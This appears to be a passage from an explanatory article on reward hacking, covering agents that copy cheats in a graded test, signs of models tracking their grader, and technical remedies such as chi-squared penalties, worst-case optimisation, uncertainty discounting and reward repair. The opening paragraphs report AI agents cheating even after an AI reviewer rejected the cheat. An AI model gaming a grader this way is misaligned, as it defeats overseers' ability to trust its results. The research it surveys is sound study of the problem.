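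Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Pursuit of the grader's approval doesn't easily explain this, although it would give an agent reason to copy an accepted cheat, which shows what the grader will pass. Imitation probably plays a part. If so, some of this behaviour belongs in the last row of the earlier table, among habits that continue whatever the grader rewards.

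Researchers can also look for the target inside the network. Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic's reports on its models. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic's researchers also suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during tasks. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so at least some of its behaviour depended on that representation. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, is among the models that seldom cheat in Gray Swan's test.

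## Keeping optimisation where the reward can be trusted

Designers usually choose a reward with a certain range of behaviour in mind, such as boats trying to win a race, and have little reason to trust it outside that range. Inverse reward design therefore treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. A more common approach keeps the reward unchanged and limits how far training can move the system away from familiar behaviour.

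*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds on this idea to define reward hacking. The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reward training. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

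The first condition excludes rewards that never had anything to do with the goal. The true reward with its sign reversed, for example, has a correlation of −1, and nobody would call it a proxy, though training on it would also end badly. The second condition sets the threshold for failure at the base policy's true reward, so a mediocre policy that improves on the base policy isn't hacking. A drawback is that if the base policy was poor enough, a policy can blatantly exploit its reward and still pass. The definition requires much less of a proxy than the hackability theorem, which in effect required identical rankings. Here the two rewards can differ by any amount on behaviour that the base policy never shows.

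### A lower limit on the true reward

The definition leads to a guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [ gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ² ]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how much the visit counts have changed. With the counts scaled to add up to 1, it is

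χ² = sum of (new count − base count)² ÷ base count

The proof splits the proxy, in standard units, into r times the true reward and a remainder whose standard deviation under the base policy is √(1 − r²). Changing the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore account for at most √(1 − r²) × √χ² of the gain in the proxy, and the rest must come from the true reward.

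Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If √χ² is 1.2, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6 × 1.2) ÷ 0.8 = 0.35 standard deviations. If the policy had to move further for the same gain, so that √χ² is 2, the lower bound falls to −0.25, and the policy may be worse than before training.

A designer can't measure the true reward but can maximise the right-hand side of the formula, which amounts to training on

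proxy − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. The penalty must be 0.87σ when r is 0.5, 0.60σ when r is 0.8 and 0.14σ when r is 0.99. It disappears if the correlation is perfect. For a reward model trained on the base policy's own behaviour, the prediction error gives some idea of r. If the mean squared error is at most 10 per cent of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.9.

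A weak correlation makes the guarantee hard to obtain. The proxy's gain cannot exceed √χ², and the lower limit is positive only if the gain is more than √(1 − r²) of that maximum. The policy therefore has to achieve more than 60 per cent of the largest gain possible for the distance it has moved when r is 0.8, and more than 95 per cent when r is 0.3.

### One rare action

Developers usually train language models on the reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the model's action probabilities and the base model's. In a task with many steps, a small change in those probabilities can lead the system to very different states.

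In one test environment in *Correlated Proxies*, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, where every plant appears to be watered. In a hypothetical simpler version, each run lasts 1,000 steps, and a robot that walks under the sprinkler stays there until the end.

| | Base robot | Trained robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of walking under the sprinkler, per step | 0.001% | 1% |
| Share of the run spent there | 0.5% | 90% |

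Until it reaches the sprinkler, the trained robot chooses the same action as the base robot about 99 per cent of the time. The KL distance between their action probabilities averages only 0.006 per step over the run. But their visit counts are very different, with a √χ² of about 12.7.

If the proxy gives half a point more per step under the sprinkler, the trained robot gains about 0.45 points per step. A KL penalty would outweigh that gain only with a weight above 75. At that weight, the robot would lose 14 points per step for a harmless change, such as watering the left-hand row 80 per cent of the time instead of 50, if it faced that choice at every step. A penalty on √χ² needs a weight of only 0.035, which would deduct 0.02 points per step for the same change.

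Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for nearly every penalty on action probabilities, however it measures or scales the difference, there is some environment in which a policy can raise the penalised proxy while lowering the true reward. Their proof uses a case in which the policy only doubles the probability of one rare action.

A chi-squared penalty discourages behaviour that was very rare under the base policy much more strongly than a KL penalty does. If training makes an answer 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence adds 999 to χ² but only ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the KL distance.

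For a chatbot, it makes no difference whether the penalty applies to action probabilities or visit counts. The prompt comes from a fixed set and the whole answer counts as one action, so the model can't influence which situations it meets. An agent that uses tools or holds a long conversation can influence them, so the choice of penalty can matter.

Visit counts are harder to work with because they can't be obtained directly from the policy network. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. They use its output to estimate how often the new policy visits each situation relative to the base policy, and lower the reward for each step in proportion to that ratio.

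### Traffic, pandemics, insulin and chatbots

They tested the penalties in three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues used, and on a language model. The traffic proxy was again average speed, and the true reward was based on commuting time. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. In the insulin task, the proxy was the cost of treatment and the true reward was the patient's health, the reverse of the earlier study. For the language model, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

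| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy led to reward hacking in every setting. A KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse, but in the pandemic and insulin tasks only the penalty on visit counts brought a real improvement over the base policy.

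The case for chi-squared over KL is weaker. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on state visits scored −10.24, better than either chi-squared version. For the language model, the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between KL runs. The "true" reward in that test is also doubtful, since the researchers found that enough optimisation could hack the larger reward model too.

The table shows each method with the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. Someone with a real task couldn't choose the weight this way, because they wouldn't know the true reward. Chi-squared penalties on visit counts seemed to work over a wider range of weights, which would make them easier to use in that situation.

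### Rare errors of enormous size

A KL penalty can fail even for a chatbot. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a proxy that equals the true quality of an answer plus an error, where huge errors are rare but not rare enough for the penalty to work. Suppose one in every t³ of the base model's answers has a proxy score of at least t, and training raises this frequency to 10/t. These answers then contribute at least 10 points to the average proxy score, however large t is.

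| Score, t | Base frequency | New frequency | KL distance | √χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 316 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10,000 |

In the last row, the model answers exactly as before 99,999 times in 100,000, so its real quality has hardly changed. The KL distance is almost zero, yet the average proxy score has risen by about 10 points or more. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a policy exists for any target score and any KL limit above zero if the proxy's scores are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the frequency of extreme scores shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If scores of at least t occurred with a frequency of e^(−t), the KL distance in the example would stay close to 10 however large t became.

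The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed penalty weight, the reward and the KL distance will both keep growing, and real quality may grow with them. They are more worried about training that holds the KL distance at a set target. The model can then change only by a limited amount, and once its average score is high, making a rare error more extreme raises the score more for the same KL distance than improving ordinary answers does.

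If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. When the larger one scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the scores looked roughly normal, which is light-tailed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were less clearly light-tailed.

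They also searched for text that the larger reward model would overrate. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But the chat model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1 per cent of the time would mean a KL distance of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search couldn't cover every possible text, and rewards from other sources may behave differently.

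Gao and colleagues found that optimising small reward models eventually lowers the gold score, which should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent. Suppose a proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on ordinary ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores nearly always belong to ordinary answers.

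Limiting the size of each reward removes the heavy tail. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But clipping can distort the goal when extreme values reflect real outcomes. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with clipped rewards receives the same penalty for losing a thousand pounds as for losing a million.

The last column of the table suggests another answer, a chi-squared penalty. It would rule these policies out because √χ² grows as the KL distance shrinks. This works here because the proxy's scores have a finite standard deviation under the base policy. If scores of at least t occurred once in every t^1.5 answers, the standard deviation would be infinite and χ² would shrink to zero along with the KL distance. Even with a finite standard deviation, a designer who estimates it from a sample will probably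 miss the rare huge scores and set the penalty too low.

### Training for the worst true reward

Many different true rewards have the same correlation with a given proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. For a policy that has raised the proxy by P standard deviations, they show that the worst possible gain in true reward is

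r·P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

In the earlier example, with r at 0.8, P at 1 and √χ² at 1.2, this comes to 0.40 standard deviations instead of 0.35. It is higher because it is the exact worst case, while the earlier formula sometimes allows for losses that no true reward with that correlation could produce. The policy must also avoid anything the base policy never does, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad such behaviour could be.

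A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This assumption excludes far-fetched rewards and lets the designer see which feature the policy is neglecting.

Liu and colleagues compared their main method with the chi-squared method from *Correlated Proxies*. The worst-case figures are in standard deviations of the true reward, and the true rewards are in their original units.

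| Setting | Worst case, chi-squared | Worst case, new method | True reward, base policy | True reward, chi-squared | True reward, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −63 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Insulin | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 |
| Language model | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The new method does much better in the worst case, which is what it optimises, but on the true reward each method scores higher in two settings. The new method's worst case is still below zero in every setting, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement over the base policy.

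In the pandemic task, the chi-squared method ended with a lower true reward than the base policy, which is the outcome it is meant to prevent. The cause may be inaccurate estimates of the visit counts, because the original procedure trains the discriminator only briefly in each round. When Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator for longer, the true reward rose to −11.06.

Both methods need a value for r, and performance can suffer if it is chosen badly. In the traffic task, Liu and colleagues trained their policy with nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a higher true reward than the base policy. They chose 0.3 because it had the best worst-case result, which can be calculated without knowing the true reward, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. One possibility is to have people score a sample of the base policy's behaviour, calculate the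 correlation between their scores and the proxy, and set r to the low end of the margin of error.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

A designer may also be able to tell directly where a reward is unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by

score = estimated value ÷ [ 1 + λ(α·σ_m + β·σ_h) ]

σ_m measures how much several networks disagree in their estimates of the action's value, and σ_h measures how much several annotators disagree in their ratings of the reward. With the weights λ at 5 and α and β at 0.5, a trap that seems to be worth 8 but has a disagreement of 1 on both measures scores 8 ÷ 6 = 1.3. A goal worth 5 with a disagreement of 0.1 on both scores 5 ÷ 1.5 = 3.3, so the agent heads for the goal.

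On a 10-by-10 grid with three traps, a standard learning algorithm visited the traps an average of 4,289.5 times in the last 100 episodes. The new method visited them 274 times, or 93.6 per cent fewer. Tests on a smaller grid showed that the agent has to act on the uncertainty and not just measure it. Visits fell only from 16.2 to 13.5 when the agent measured both kinds of disagreement without discounting for them. They fell to 4 when it discounted for disagreement between the networks, to 9 when it discounted for disagreement between the annotators, and almost to zero when it discounted for both.

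The test conditions strongly favoured the method. Singha used simulated annotators and programmed one to rate the traps as mildly attractive and another to rate them erratically, so their disagreement marked the places to avoid. On the larger grid, the agent's average reward was only 1.23, although the reward for reaching the goal was 10, so it may have avoided the traps without often finishing the task.

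Singha proves that learning with rewards discounted for uncertainty settles on a stable answer, but not that the answer is better by the true reward. Whether it is better depends on the assumption that rewards are most wrong where the estimates disagree most. CoastRunners awarded points for every target with no uncertainty, so networks with enough experience of the lagoon would probably have agreed on its value. The formula also goes wrong when values are negative. An uncertain loss of 12 might score −2, which looks better than a certain loss of 3.

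### Repairing the reward

All these methods leave the error in the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct it using people's preferences:

repaired reward = original proxy + g

The correction, g, is a network that starts at zero. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
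2. Ask people to compare its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one already in use.
3. Fit g to all the comparisons so far.

A comparison usually leaves several ways to correct the reward. Suppose a boat earns 20 points for circling in a lagoon and 12 for finishing the race, and people prefer the finish. Either adding 9 points for finishing or taking 9 away from circling would reverse the order. The method favours taking points away from circling, because in most known cases of reward hacking the reward for bad behaviour is too high. It therefore penalises any correction to the reward for the run that people preferred. When the original proxy already ranked two runs correctly, the method penalises corrections to either one. Both penalties fade over time, so the method can still correct other kinds of mistake by the designer.

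Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that their method matched or beat every alternative they tried on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks. It needed substantially fewer comparisons to reach good performance than learning a reward from scratch. A formula generated the preferences in these experiments, and real people might answer less consistently.

They prove a more modest result about *regret*, the total amount by which the policies tried during learning fall short of the best one. In small environments where the true return is a weighted sum of known features, a variant of the method that deliberately explores uncertain options has the same upper limit on regret as an earlier preference-based method, apart from constant factors. Average regret therefore shrinks towards zero as learning continues, even if the original proxy was badly wrong. The theorem doesn't cover the network-based version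 used in the experiments, or show that starting from a proxy saves comparisons.

### Good behaviour that nobody expected

Staying close to familiar behaviour also rules out improvements that nobody had thought of. The guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* doesn't cover a policy that does anything the base policy never does. Even for familiar behaviour, it can fail to show an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a policy that does nothing new improves both the proxy and the true reward, yet the guarantee's lower limit never rises above zero. The pandemic results give some idea of how much true reward caution can lose. Training on the true reward reached −2.65, while the best penalised policy reached only −10.24, although part of that difference must be due to the political costs missing from the proxy.

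AlphaGo's stone on the fifth line shows the same problem. If human players would choose that move one time in 10,000, a policy that always played it in that position would have a KL distance of 9.2 there and a χ² of 9,999. A strong penalty on either measure could have prevented the move. Go doesn't need that penalty because the reward records winning. But a designer with a less reliable reward can't tell from the distance alone whether a strange move is brilliant or an exploit.

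With a better base policy, a fixed penalty discourages less good behaviour, because less of it lies far from the base policy. The alternatives to a fixed penalty also discourage good behaviour that is unfamiliar. Training for the worst case treats unfamiliar behaviour as potentially disastrous, and discounting lowers its score because estimates tend to disagree about things the agent has rarely tried. Reward repair leaves more room for unexpected good behaviour, because a person can look at an unfamiliar run and prefer it. But that person has to recognise that the run is good, which can be difficult, since even AlphaGo's move looked like a mistake at first.
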